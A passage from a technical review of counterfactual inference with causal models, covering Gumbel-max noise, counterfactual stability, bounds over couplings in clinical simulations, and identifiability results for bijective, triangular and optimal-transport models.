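Both models are stable for this pair of distributions. Treatment multiplies the probabilities of bad, better and best by 1, 0.67 and 1.2, so stability allows a "better" patient to move to either bad or best. "Better" has the lowest factor, so nobody can move into it, and the 20% of people who are "better" with treatment must all come from the 30% who are "better" without it. This is why both models, like every stable model, give her a 67% chance of staying "better" with treatment. But stability doesn't restrict how the remaining third divides between bad and best, so the chance that treatment would have made her outcome bad can be anywhere from 0% to 33%.

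*Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of the first calculation. Under the Gumbel-max rule, the chance that the outcome is i in both worlds is 1 / (1 + S), where S is the sum, over every other category j, of the larger of p_j / p_i and p′_j / p′_i. In the four-category example, this gives a patient in category 2 a 77% chance of staying there. The other 23% goes to category 4, the only other category that stability allows.

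### Debugging a treatment policy for sepsis

Oberst and Sontag tested the method on a simulation of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each simulated patient has four vital signs: heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more. Doctors can use antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure, and mechanical ventilation. A patient dies if three or more vital signs are abnormal at once. The hospital discharges a patient when all four are normal and all treatment has stopped. A discharge scores +1, a death scores −1, and a patient still in hospital after 20 steps scores 0.

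The simulated doctors followed a nearly ideal policy that took everything into account, including diabetes, but chose a random alternative 5% of the time. Oberst and Sontag recorded 1,000 patients treated this way, then removed glucose and diabetes from the data. A program used the remaining data to estimate how each treatment changes a patient's condition and to work out the policy that looked best.

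The new policy was much worse than the doctors', but standard checks suggested it was better. In 100 repetitions of the experiment, the doctors' average score was 0.31. One check, which gives more weight to recorded patients whose treatment matched the new policy, estimated a score of 0.61. Simulating patients with the learned model gave 0.81. When Oberst and Sontag ran the new policy in the real simulator, it scored −0.27.

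They then used the Gumbel-max rule to generate five counterfactual histories for each of the 1,000 recorded patients. The average score was again far too optimistic. But each patient now had both an actual outcome and a predicted one, so they could flag the 10% who had died but were predicted to live under the new policy.

A doctor can check a claim like that against a patient's chart. For one flagged patient, the chart showed dangerously low glucose at several points when the new policy would have stopped treatment. The model predicted a quick discharge because its data did not include glucose, and patients in that data whose other three vital signs were normal usually went home once treatment stopped.

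The exercise shows that counterfactuals can help find errors in a model even when the counterfactuals themselves are wrong, but not that the Gumbel-max rule gives the right answer for any patient. The error was in the learned probabilities, which every interventionally equivalent model shares. Oberst and Sontag also prove that averaging the counterfactual scores over the recorded patients recovers the policy's expected score under the model, whatever the choice of noise. So the Gumbel-max rule affects which patients the method flags, but it can't make the average more or less accurate. Oberst and Sontag did not compare the flagged patients with those that another noise model would have picked, and they suggest studying how much the choice of noise model matters.

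The same reasoning applies to a test in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025), where Gumbel-max counterfactuals closely matched a policy's true average score in a navigation task. The match suggests that the software works, but any other coupling of the same probabilities should also have matched the true average.

### Objections to stability, and possible replies

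Haugh and Singal use the bad, better and best outcomes to argue that stability can allow the kind of counterfactual it seems meant to exclude. Suppose doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse. Stability still allows a "better" patient to become "bad", because the probability of "better" falls while that of "bad" stays the same. Under the Gumbel-max rule, this change has a 6% chance. They conclude that anyone who assumes stability should justify it with knowledge of the application.

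A defender can reply that these outcomes have an order, which the Gumbel-max rule ignores. Lorberbom and colleagues describe stability as a generalisation of monotonicity to *unordered* categories. For ordered categories, Sinnott and colleagues recommend a single noise term whose value stays the same for each person in both worlds. The noise and the causes determine a hidden score, and fixed cut-points divide the scores into categories. In the treatment example, this model gives the same answer as the ordered intervals, so nobody gets worse. Some systems need both kinds of model. For example, a bank might sort applicants into ordered risk tiers and then use the tier to choose among unordered loan products.

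Sinnott and colleagues measured the effects of treating ordered outcomes as unordered, and vice versa, using artificial data with known counterfactuals. Applying the Gumbel-max rule to ordered outcomes roughly tripled the counterfactual error, although the model fitted the observed data about as well. More data improved the fit but did not remove the error. Imposing a false order on unordered categories made the fit itself worse, so an analyst has some chance of noticing that mistake. These tests support choosing a model that suits the type of outcome, but they don't show that real patients keep their ranks.

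Haugh and Singal also object that assuming stability isn't enough to justify using the Gumbel-max rule. Oberst and Sontag had left open whether another stable model could reproduce any set of probabilities. Haugh and Singal studied a model of breast cancer in which an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for scans and the patient later dies. They computed the smallest and largest probability, among all stable models, that scans would have saved her. The two numbers differed, so the Gumbel-max model is not the only stable one.

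Counterfactual stability alone doesn't make counterfactual expectations identifiable from data. In the treatment example, it still allows a range from 0% to 33%. The difference between the stability condition and the Gumbel-max model is easy to miss. For example, *Counterfactually Guided Policy Transfer in Clinical Settings* (Killian, Ghassemi and Joshi, 2020) presents stability as a property needed for identifying these expectations.

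Lally and colleagues calculated bounds on counterfactual probabilities in several simulated environments, including one for sepsis, and found that assuming stability barely narrowed them. For the changes in sepsis patients' condition that remained possible, the bounds averaged 14 percentage points wide with or without stability. In a navigation task with unreliable movement, stability reduced the average width only from 64.6 to 63.8 points. An analyst who gets a single number from a Gumbel-max model is therefore relying mostly on the choice of Gumbel noise.

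That choice can have odd effects. In an example from Lally and colleagues, a system in state 0 moves next to state 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and it actually moved to state 1. From state 1, it would move to state 0 with probability 0.4 or state 2 with probability 0.6. Given the actual move, the Gumbel-max rule changes these probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65, even though the move seems to give no reason to favour either state, since both were equally likely and neither happened. In terms of the race, both of the other runners lost to state 1, so each had some minimum delay, and the same delay adds more time for the slower runner.

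Lally and colleagues therefore add another condition. If an outcome was possible but didn't happen, its counterfactual probability can't be higher than its ordinary probability under the alternative action. In their example, this restores 0.4 and 0.6. It wouldn't fully answer the objection about ordered outcomes, because it would only lower the "better" patient's largest possible chance of a bad outcome from 33% to 20%.

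The Gumbel-max rule is convenient, but that is not evidence that the world follows it. Oberst and Sontag presented it only as a model that may be realistic in some settings. It treats all categories alike, works for any set of probabilities, and covers any number of alternative actions with the same noise. It also can't be replaced by a rule that always keeps the outcome unchanged as often as the probabilities allow, because Lorberbom and colleagues prove that no single noise model can do this for every pair of distributions over three categories.

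It is debatable whether outcomes should be stable at all. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, describes stability as a bias towards counterfactual outcomes close to the actual one. If an outcome is equally likely to take any of 1,000 values whatever the input, stability implies that a different input would have led to the same value. This is plausible for a patient whose treatment has no effect, but less so for a lottery machine that would have made a fresh draw. Beckers adds that the bias is unhelpful for explaining an output by finding a small change to the input that would have led to a very different output, because stability makes such cases harder to find.

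Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) write in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* that stability nevertheless remains a standard assumption for sequences of decisions. They warn that many analyses also fix a single model, typically Gumbel-max, which may lead to invalid conclusions.

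## How much the answer changes across noise models for discrete outcomes

An analyst who doesn't want to use Gumbel-max noise by default can choose another noise model and explain why, or compute the answer under every model that fits the data and report the range.

### Keeping outcomes the same as often as possible

One reason to pick a model is that it changes people's outcomes as rarely as the probabilities allow. A coupling of two distributions p and q that does this is called a maximal coupling. Outcome i can't occur in both worlds more often than it occurs in either one, so the two outcomes agree with probability at most Σ min(p_i, q_i).

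Gumbel-max does not always reach this limit. In the earlier treatment example, the probabilities of bad, better and best are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 without treatment and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 with it. The 1 / (1 + S) formula that Lorberbom and colleagues proved gives these chances of having the same outcome in both worlds:

- Bad: 1 / (1 + 1.5 + 3) = 0.182
- Better: 1 / (1 + 1 + 3) = 0.2
- Best: 1 / (1 + 0.4 + 0.6) = 0.5

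Under Gumbel-max, treatment therefore leaves the outcome unchanged for about 88% of people. The maximum is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.9, or 90%, which the ordered intervals reach. Gumbel-max falls short because 1.8% of people move from bad to best and another 1.8% move from better to bad.

The shortfall can be larger, but Lorberbom and colleagues show that Gumbel-max always keeps outcomes the same at least half as often as a maximal coupling does. The maximum probability that both outcomes are i is min(p_i, q_i), which equals 1 / (1 + max(Σ p_j/p_i, Σ q_j/q_i)), where the sums run over every other category j. Gumbel-max replaces the larger of the two sums with the sum of the larger term for each j. That sum is at most the two original sums added together, and so at most twice the larger one. The maximum can be nearly twice the Gumbel-max probability. If p is (0.1, 0.9, 0) and q is (0.1, 0, 0.9),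 the maximum is 10% and Gumbel-max gives 5.3%.

To see why no other noise model can be maximal for every pair of distributions either, imagine three drugs for patients who leave intensive care for a surgical ward, a heart ward or a rehabilitation clinic:

- Under drug A, half go to the surgical ward and half to the heart ward.
- Under drug B, half go to the surgical ward and half to rehabilitation.
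- Under drug C, half go to the heart ward and half to rehabilitation.

A maximal rule has to send the same half of the patients to the surgical ward under A and B. The remaining patients go to the heart ward under A and to rehabilitation under B. Under C, these remaining patients would all have to go to the heart ward to agree with A as often as possible, but to rehabilitation to agree with B as often as possible. We can build a maximal coupling for any two of the drugs, but a noise model has to cover all three with the same noise.

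### Training a noise model for a purpose

Since no rule is best for every comparison, Lorberbom and colleagues train a noise model for the comparisons an analyst cares about. Their main criterion is the variance of the treatment effect. The analyst gives each outcome a score, and a patient's treatment effect is the difference between her scores with and without treatment. Experiments determine the average effect but not how much the effect varies between patients. In the 70/50 trial, with a score of 1 for recovery, the average effect is 0.2 under every model. The variance is 0.16 in the best-matched model, 0.46 in the independent one and 0.76 in the opposed one. Estimating the average by simulation would therefore require almost five times as many patients under the opposed model as under the best-matched one for the same precision.

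The trainable model first draws a hidden cluster for each patient, independently of the treatment. A neural network gives each cluster its own outcome probabilities, corrected so that their average across clusters matches the required probabilities. The Gumbel-max rule then picks the outcome using the probabilities for the patient's cluster. The model reduces to ordinary Gumbel-max if there is only one cluster. When there are several, they can act as response types, and training adjusts them to lower the variance. For a question about one patient, the program infers her likely cluster from her actual outcome and then samples the Gumbel noise as before.

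In tests where the score rose steadily from one category to the next, the average variance was 14.0 under Gumbel-max, 8.8 under the trained model, and 8.1 under ordered intervals, which was the minimum. When the score went up and down across the categories, the variance was 0.91 under ordered intervals, 0.83 under independent noise, 0.50 under Gumbel-max, and 0.21 under the trained model, with a minimum of 0.11. The trained model also had a lower variance than the fixed rules in the sepsis simulation, although that test covered single treatment steps, not whole hospital stays.

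This is a good reason to use the trained model to estimate an average, because every coupling gives the correct average and only the speed of convergence differs. It is a much weaker reason to believe what the model implies about one patient. Lorberbom and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment can confirm or reject the choice and that some people might call it unprincipled, but they reply that an analyst can build principles such as stability into the criterion. The trained model also depends on the scores assigned to outcomes, however, so two hospitals that score the same outcomes differently could get different answers about where a patient would have gone, even though the scores don't affect where she goes.

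### Matching the noise to the type of outcome

Sinnott and colleagues argue that the type of variable should restrict the choice of noise model before anyone considers a criterion. Their ordered and unordered models give the same coupling when there are two outcomes, so the choice between them matters only when there are three or more.

In one of the simulated systems, giving Gumbel-max the true outcome probabilities removed only about a tenth of its extra error on ordered outcomes. Imperfect learning therefore caused only that part of the extra error, and the rest came from the coupling.

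Errors can also spread from one variable to another. In a second system, an ordered variable affects an unordered one. Modelling the first as ordered roughly halved the counterfactual error in the second, even though the second variable's model had not changed.

This rule is practical because it is usually easy to find out whether an outcome is ordered, but the ordering doesn't determine the coupling. For example, recovery is clearly better than non-recovery, but a drug like the hormone supplement could still reverse who recovers.

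### Searching over every model that fits

Haugh and Singal treat the coupling as unknown and use a computer to search for the couplings that give the smallest and largest answers.

In the treatment example, the unknowns are nine shares, one for each combination of an untreated and a treated outcome. The shares have to add up to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 across the untreated outcomes and to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 across the treated ones, and none can be negative. An extra assumption enters by setting some shares to zero. For a patient whose outcome was "better" without treatment, this gives:

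| Assumption | Changes from untreated to treated outcome that it rules out | Chance of the best outcome with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0–100% |
| Stability | bad to better, best to bad, best to better | 0–33% |
| Treatment makes nobody worse | better to bad, best to bad, best to better | 33% |

Stability and the last assumption rule out the same two changes, and each also rules out a third that the other allows. Because of this difference, one assumption leaves a range of 33 points and the other gives a single number.

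The paper's main application is the breast cancer case, in which an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for scans and the patient later dies. A court wants to know the probability that she would have survived if the insurer had paid. The model uses six-month time steps, and at each step the patient is in one of seven conditions: healthy, undiagnosed early cancer, undiagnosed invasive cancer, each of these cancers after diagnosis, recovered, or dead. Her condition is partly hidden because only scans reveal it, and they can be wrong.

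The unknown coupling is now much larger. A patient has a potential next condition for every combination of present condition and scan result. With seven of each, that makes 49 potential responses with seven possible values apiece, or more than 10⁴¹ combinations. After removing impossible transitions, such as leaving death, Haugh and Singal were left with 16,124 variables. These have to satisfy three sets of linear constraints:

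- Each potential response, taken separately, has its known probabilities.
- The probability of any pair of responses is the sum of the probabilities of all the combinations that contain it.
- No probability is negative.

Stability again sets some of the pair probabilities to zero, and so does a condition Haugh and Singal call pathwise monotonicity. Under pathwise monotonicity, for example, if an undetected early cancer stayed early for six months, detecting and treating it would not have made it invasive or fatal in that time.

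The quantity to minimise or maximise is harder to handle than the constraints. The patient's chance of survival depends on several consecutive steps, so it is a polynomial containing products of pair probabilities. Her true medical history is also unknown, so the program simulates 100 histories consistent with her records and averages over them. A solver that guarantees a global optimum took up to about two hours for a five-year period. A reformulated version handled 100 steps in a few hours.

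The results differ sharply between two patients. The first had a clean scan, then lost coverage, and died without a diagnosis. Under every model that fits, her chance of surviving if the insurer had paid is above 85%. That chance varies across the models by about 10 percentage points with no extra assumption, 5 with stability and 1 with pathwise monotonicity. A court deciding whether the refusal more probably than not caused her death does not need to choose between noise models.

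The second patient's insurer restored coverage shortly before her death. A scan found invasive cancer, she began treatment, and she died in the next period. Only about 1% of treated patients with invasive cancer die in a given period, compared with about 15% of untreated ones, so her death suggests an unusually aggressive cancer that earlier scans might not have stopped. The range for her chance of survival is wide, with a lower limit close to zero. Assuming stability or monotonicity narrows this range considerably, so the conclusion depends heavily on an assumption that no trial can check.

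An estimate that ignores a patient's history would miss this difference. Few people die of breast cancer within five years, so simulating the model with full coverage gives a chance of survival near 100% for anyone, which can fall outside the range for the patient in question.

### Disagreement over many steps

The sepsis simulation is a Markov decision process, in which an agent chooses an action at each step and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and that action. Each step has its own noise, so what happened at one step is evidence only about that step's noise.

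Small disagreements between models can compound over several steps. Suppose a patient goes without a drug for three months and has a bad month each time. In any month, the drug would raise the chance of a good month from 50% to 70%, whatever happened before. The chance that the drug would have turned a particular bad month into a good one is between 40% and 100%, as it was for Ana. The chance that all three months would have been good with the drug is between 0.4³, or 6.4%, and 100%. The disagreement grows less for some other quantities, such as the expected number of good months with the drug, which is between 1.2 and 3.

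Searching over all couplings directly is infeasible for most such processes. One setting of the noise specifies the next state for every combination of state and action, so ten states and two actions give 10²⁰ settings. Lally and colleagues proved in 2025 that the search is unnecessary. Suppose the observed transition had probability p, and the alternative action would lead to some state with probability q. Without further assumptions, the chance that it would have led there, given the observed transition, is at least the larger of 0 and (q − (1 − p)) / p, and at most the smaller of 1 and q / p. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.7, this gives Ana's range of 40–100%.

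They recommend adding two assumptions, stability and counterfactual monotonicity, because little can be concluded from many wide ranges in a row. Counterfactual monotonicity combines their condition on outcomes that were possible but didn't happen with a rule that seeing an outcome can't make it less likely under another action. Adding the assumptions makes the formulas slightly longer, and an analyst who rejects either one can drop it.

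The result is an interval counterfactual process, in which every transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single one. A program can use these ranges to find the policy with the highest guaranteed expected reward. It works backwards from the last step and, in each state, picks the action with the highest expected reward when the probabilities take their least favourable values within the ranges.

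Lally and colleagues compared the robust policies with ones based on Gumbel-max, scoring both in the worst process that fits. In the sepsis simulation, the robust policies averaged 1,660 points and the Gumbel-max policies −85. In a navigation task with unreliable movement, the averages were −81 and −230 respectively. The robust policies were bound to score higher, because the program chose them for their worst case, but the test does show how much a Gumbel-max policy can lose if the noise model is wrong.

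This guarantee tends to keep robust policies close to what the agent really did. Repeating the actual action in the same state would have led to the same next state, so its outcome is the same in every process that fits. The outcome probabilities for every other action vary across those processes, and a robust policy judges the action by its worst case. For one simulated sepsis patient whose treatment ended in catastrophe, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average than the robust policy over a sample of the processes that fit, although neither reliably improved on what had happened.

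### When the probabilities are also uncertain

These ranges assume that the analyst knows the transition probabilities exactly. In an October 2026 extension, Lally and colleagues replace each probability with a confidence interval estimated from data, and derive ranges that cover both kinds of uncertainty. The two behave differently as data accumulate. In an easier version of the navigation task, a good policy had a true average value of 333. The averages of its worst-case and best-case counterfactual values were:

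| Transition probabilities | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated from 10,000 paths | 183 | 398 |
| Estimated from 1,000,000 paths | 241 | 389 |
| Known exactly | 249 | 387 |

With more data, the range approaches 249–387 but can't get narrower than that. Any single noise model would still give an average close to 333, so the remaining width arises because the models give different results for individual paths, and the worst cases for different paths occur under different models.

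The same work computes the fewest actions an agent would have had to change to be sure of a better result. On one path in the navigation task that ended in a fire, changing one action would have avoided the fire in most cases, but the agent would not have reached the goal. Changing two would have taken it to the goal more than 60% of the time, even in an unfavourable process. Gumbel-max often underestimated the number of changes needed. An investigator who relied on it could conclude that one different decision would have been enough, when other models that fit the same data imply that it wouldn't. The robust method can overestimate the number, because its ranges may allow combinations of probabilities that no single causal model produces.

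All these methods assume that every chance event would have come out the same way if the circumstances had been the same. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Lally, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. It separates hidden factors that stay fixed, such as a patient's diabetes, from chance that would have played out afresh under a different action. If there is no hidden factor, Ana's chance of recovering with the drug is 70%, as in the independent model. If there is one, the analyst sets a limit on how far it can shift the odds of each next state. To choose the limit, Lally and colleagues hide each recorded vital sign in turn, measure how much the odds shift, and assume that the hidden factor matters no more than the most influential vital sign.

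The method was tested on ten diabetic and ten non-diabetic patients in the sepsis simulation, with diabetes missing from the data. Death scored −10 and discharge 10. The new policies improved on the recorded treatment by an average of 7.4 points for diabetic patients and 5.0 for the others, but the results varied widely. The method's cautious estimates had been 3.4 and −0.5, respectively.

### What each approach assumes and costs

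| Approach | Main assumption about the noise | Output | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | Independent Gumbel noise for each outcome | One probability | Sampling; 55 to 2,940 seconds per process in the 2025 tests |
| Trained model, Lorberbom and colleagues | The coupling that best meets a chosen criterion | One probability | Training a neural network for each set of comparisons |
| Type-matched model, Sinnott and colleagues | Ranks persist for ordered outcomes; Gumbel noise for unordered ones | One probability | Fitting each variable, then sampling |
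| Search over couplings, Haugh and Singal | None required; stability or monotonicity optional | A range | Up to about two hours for ten steps |
| Interval process, Lally and colleagues | Stability and counterfactual monotonicity, both optional | A range and a robust policy | Formulas; 0.3 to 688 seconds on the same tests as Gumbel-max |
| Interval process with estimated probabilities, Lally and colleagues | Stability and counterfactual monotonicity | A wider range and the fewest changes that guarantee a result | 10 seconds on an aircraft task that took Gumbel-max 293 |
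| Fresh chance plus a hidden factor, Lally and colleagues | A limit on the hidden factor's influence | A worst-case value and a robust policy | A hard optimisation for each state, action and step |

Computing the range with the formulas was 4 to 251 times faster than sampling Gumbel noise, so speed is no longer a good reason to choose a Gumbel-max model for these decision processes.

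## Monotone and bijective models for continuous outcomes

When an outcome is discrete, many noise values can produce the same result. Half the untreated patients in the 70/50 trial fail to recover, and they cannot be told apart from the records. A continuous measurement gives more information about each patient, and with one further assumption it determines the patient's counterfactual outcome exactly.

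### Keeping the same rank

Suppose the doctors in the trial measure a health score and count a patient as recovered if the score is above 5. Untreated scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, so 50% recover. Treated scores are spread evenly from 3.5 to 8.5, so 70% recover. Ana went untreated and scored 4. What would she have scored with the drug?

In a monotone model, Y = f(X, U), where U is a single number independent of the treatment X, and f strictly increases with U both with and without the drug. Everyone with a lower U than Ana then scores below her in both cases, so she keeps her rank. Her untreated score of 4 is above 40% of untreated scores. The treated score with the same rank is 3.5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.5, so in this model she would have recovered with the drug.

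For the general formula, let F_x(y) be the share of units whose outcome is at most y when X = x. For a unit with noise u, outcome y under x, and outcome y′ under x′:

- F_x(y) = P(f(x, U) ≤ f(x, u)) = P(U ≤ u), because f increases with U.
- F_x′(y′) = P(U ≤ u), for the same reason.
- Therefore y′ = F_x′⁻¹(F_x(y)).

A trial provides both distribution functions, and neither f nor U appears in the last line. Every model that satisfies the assumption therefore gives the same answer. The formula also holds if f strictly decreases with U under every treatment, because this reverses the ranks for all treatments alike.

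Under this formula, untreated patients who scored between 3 and 5 would have recovered with the drug, and those who scored below 3 would not. The first group makes up 40% of the untreated patients who did not recover, as in the best-matched model, but here each patient's score determines her group.

The assumption that the outcome increases with the noise does not rule out harm, unlike the monotonicity assumption that treatment never lowers the outcome. A patient who scores 9 without the drug would score 8 with it, even though she keeps her rank among patients.

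Additive-noise models, Y = g(X) + U, implicitly assume rank preservation, as in the dose example. Two common generalisations make the same assumption. A location-scale model, Y = l(X) + s(X)·U with s positive, also lets the treatment change the spread of outcomes, as it does for the health scores. A post-nonlinear model, Y = h(g(X) + U), applies an invertible function h to the sum.

### Three settings with a unique answer

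*Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah, 2023) places these models in a wider class called bijective generation mechanisms. For each setting of the direct causes, the function matches noise values one-to-one with outcomes. Abduction therefore yields exactly one noise value, and each counterfactual outcome is a single number.

Yes-or-no recovery usually doesn't fit this class. The noise would need exactly two values, with probabilities p and 1 − p, so every recovery rate would have to be p or 1 − p. The rates couldn't be 70% under one treatment and 50% under another, for example.

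Two bijective models can fit the same data and still give different single numbers. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that they agree on all counterfactuals exactly when an invertible function converts one model's noise into the other's and this function does not depend on X. They then give three sets of conditions under which observational data and the causal graph guarantee this:

- **No confounding.** U is independent of X. The outcome is one number, and it strictly increases with U at every x or strictly decreases with U at every x.
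- **An instrument.** A variable I is independent of U and affects the outcome only through X. The outcome is again one number, with the same monotonicity condition. The functions and their inverses are twice differentiable, and the joint distribution of I, X and the outcome is differentiable in the outcome. X has n possible values and I has at least n. Every combination of u and x has positive density. Finally, the n × n matrix of probabilities P(x | u, i) has a determinant whose absolute value stays above some positive constant for all u.
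- **A measured common cause.** U and X are independent given a measured variable Z. The outcome and the noise can have any number of dimensions d, and the function need only be bijective. The Jacobian determinants of the function and its inverse, which measure how much they stretch volumes, must be differentiable in x. For every u, there must also be d + 1 values of Z for which the rows [p(u | z), ∇p(u | z)] form an invertible matrix.

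The rank argument proves the first case. It fails in the second because people who choose different treatments may differ in U, so a person's rank among those with the same treatment may not be her rank in the population. The proof of the second case instead expresses each model's noise as a population rank between 0 and 1. Let s(x, r) be the rank in one model that corresponds to rank r in the other, for a unit with treatment x. Since the instrument is independent of both ranks, Σ_x P(x | s(x, r), i) · ∂s/∂r = 1 for every instrument value i. The two ranks agree at r = 0, where the only solution to the n equations has every slope ∂s/∂r equal to 1. The ranks therefore agree for r slightly above 0, and repeating the argument extends the agreement to r = 1.

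For the third case, let g(x, û) convert the second model's noise into the first's. The change-of-variables formula gives p̂(û | z) = p(g(x, û) | z) · |det J_g|. The left side does not depend on x, so the right side's derivative with respect to x is zero. Each value of Z therefore gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, which are the rates at which the d coordinates of g and the determinant change with x. If d + 1 of these equations are linearly independent, all the rates must be zero, so g does not depend on x.

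### Rotating the noise

Without such a Z, bijectivity does not make counterfactuals unique. One model of the dose example was bijective at every dose but reversed patients' ranks between low and high doses. With one-dimensional noise, such a reversal is the only continuous, invertible way to rearrange units without changing the distribution. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, 2023) shows that two dimensions allow infinitely many such rearrangements. Suppose the outcome Y is a pair of measurements and the noise U is a pair of independent standard Gaussians, with Y = U without treatment and Y = (5, 5) + U with it. An untreated patient at (2, 0) would have been at (7, 5) with treatment.

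If the treated function first rotates U by 90 degrees around the origin, the same patient's outcome under treatment would have been (5, 7). Other angles could put it anywhere on a circle of radius 2 around (5, 5). The Gaussian has the same density in every direction, so the distribution of treated outcomes stays the same and no experiment can determine the angle. But the rotation changes the counterfactual outcome of every patient except one whose U is exactly at the origin, which has probability zero.

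Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman show that the construction works for any function of two-dimensional noise, invertible or not, unless rotating the noise doesn't change the outcome. In that case, one-dimensional noise is enough.

The rotation also shows how a measured common cause can help. Suppose the common cause Z takes three values, each of which moves the Gaussian to a different centre without changing its circular shape. A rotation around one centre moves the other two, so it no longer fits the data. In two dimensions, three centres satisfy the condition on Z if they don't lie on one line.

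### Triangular models

Without a helpful Z, an analyst has to restrict the functions. In *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, Chen and Du (2025) first ask how closely two models must match to agree on every counterfactual. They call two acyclic models exogenously isomorphic if the models share a causal order and each variable's noise term in one model converts one-to-one into its noise term in the other. The conversions must turn one model's noise distribution into the other's, and the functions must give the same outcomes for matching noise under every setting of the causes.

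Two isomorphic models agree on all counterfactuals, even if their noise distributions differ. Models are isomorphic only if the same conversion between their noise values works for all values of the causes. The conversion between the rotated and unrotated models changes with the causes, so they are not isomorphic.

Chen and Du use triangular functions to guarantee an isomorphism. The first coordinate of the outcome depends only on the first noise coordinate, the second only on the first two, and so on. These functions are called triangular because all the entries on one side of the diagonal in their matrix of derivatives are zero. Each outcome coordinate must also strictly increase with its own noise coordinate in every context, or strictly decrease with it in every context. An example is Y = b(X) + A(X)·U, where A(X) is a lower triangular matrix with positive diagonal entries.

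Under these conditions, all counterfactuals are identified if the noise terms of different variables are independent, the observational distribution has strictly positive density, and the analyst knows a causal order, though not necessarily the full causal graph. The proof relies on a known result that only one increasing triangular map exists between two distributions with positive density. This map preserves each unit's rank on the first coordinate, then its rank on the second among units with the same first coordinate, and so on.

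This makes the order of coordinates matter. Suppose a trial records blood pressure and heart rate as deviations from the average in each group. Without the drug, the two measurements are independent Gaussians with standard deviations of 2 and 1. With the drug, both standard deviations are 1 and the correlation is 0.6. One patient without the drug has a blood pressure 2 above the group average and a heart rate equal to the average.

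If blood pressure comes first, hers stays one standard deviation above average, so her treated blood pressure is 1. Her heart rate is the median for untreated patients with her blood pressure, so her treated heart rate is the median for treated patients with a blood pressure of 1, which is 0.6. If heart rate comes first, it stays at 0. Treated patients with a heart rate of 0 have blood pressures with a standard deviation of 0.8, so hers is 0.8. The two orders fit the trial equally well. For an image with thousands of pixels, it is hard to see what would make one order correct.

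### Optimal transport

*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, by De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), avoids choosing an order. Their map turns the noise distribution into the outcome distribution while moving points by the smallest possible average squared distance. A 1991 theorem by Yann Brenier implies that this map is essentially unique and is the gradient of a convex function, so it cannot contain a rotation.

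Their identification theorem assumes that:

- the noise is independent of the direct causes and has the same number of dimensions as the outcome
- both distributions have densities bounded above and away from zero on bounded convex regions
- the noise is uniform on a cube
- the true function is the optimal map from this noise.

"Dynamic" means that a differential equation represents the map by moving each point gradually from its noise value to its outcome. Running the equation backwards under the actual treatment performs abduction, and running it forwards under the alternative treatment gives the prediction. The paper also extends the instrument result to several dimensions, and shows that bijectivity and a condition like the one on Z are enough in some cases where the treatment works only through a measured intermediate variable.

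De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues describe optimal maps as the many-dimensional version of keeping one's rank, because (T(u₁) − T(u₂)) · (u₁ − u₂) is never negative. But a rotation by 30 degrees satisfies that inequality too. The uniqueness comes from requiring the smallest squared distance, which depends on choices that do not matter in one dimension. The blood pressure example shows this, using standard Gaussian noise to keep the arithmetic simple:

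| Model | Blood pressure with the drug | Heart rate with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Triangular, blood pressure first | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Triangular, heart rate first | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Optimal transport | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Optimal transport, with blood pressure in units half as large | 0.98 | 0.42 |

The last row is in the original units for comparison. Changing the units changes which movements count as long, which changes the map. Doubling the spread of the first noise coordinate instead of changing the units would give the same numbers as the last row. The theorem gives a unique answer only after the analyst fixes the units and the noise distribution, and neither choice affects how well the model fits.

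### Mechanisms that change direction

In some physical systems, the same hidden disturbance has opposite effects in different situations. For example, if a robot's finger touches a box slightly off-centre, the box may turn left or right depending on the angle of the push. *Counterfactual Identifiability Beyond Global Monotonicity*, by Tan, Chen and Du (2026), covers triangular models of this kind. Each function in these models is bijective in the noise when the causes are fixed, but it can increase with the noise in one context and decrease in another.

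One way to get a unique answer is to require that the conversion between the noise terms of any two observationally equivalent models be the same in every context. For triangular models with bijective functions and the same causal order, this condition is provably equivalent to exogenous isomorphism.

The condition is very demanding. In their own example, the two models that violate it differ by a change of sign, as in the dose example. Reversing the ranks in some contexts creates a similar rival for any model with independent continuous noise, so the condition, read literally, excludes all such models whenever a variable has a cause. To use the theorem, an analyst has to exclude some rivals in advance, for example by specifying where the direction changes, and observational data cannot provide that information.

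Tan and colleagues tested a learned model with built-in direction switches on simulated systems whose direction changed at a threshold. Its mean squared counterfactual error was 0.16, compared with 0.73 for a monotone triangular model, and it got the direction right about 98% of the time. Since a monotone model can fit such data equally well, the improvement must come from something other than fit, such as an inductive bias that suits these systems.

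The results on simulated robot tasks were mixed. In a door-opening task, the new model was 96% accurate across three runs at predicting whether the alternative action would succeed, compared with 71% and 55% for two neural-network baselines. However, the better baseline's error in predicting the door's angle was less than half the new model's. In a box-pushing task, where direction changes mattered less, a linear model was 75% accurate at predicting success and the new model was 56% accurate.

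### How far learned models can be wrong

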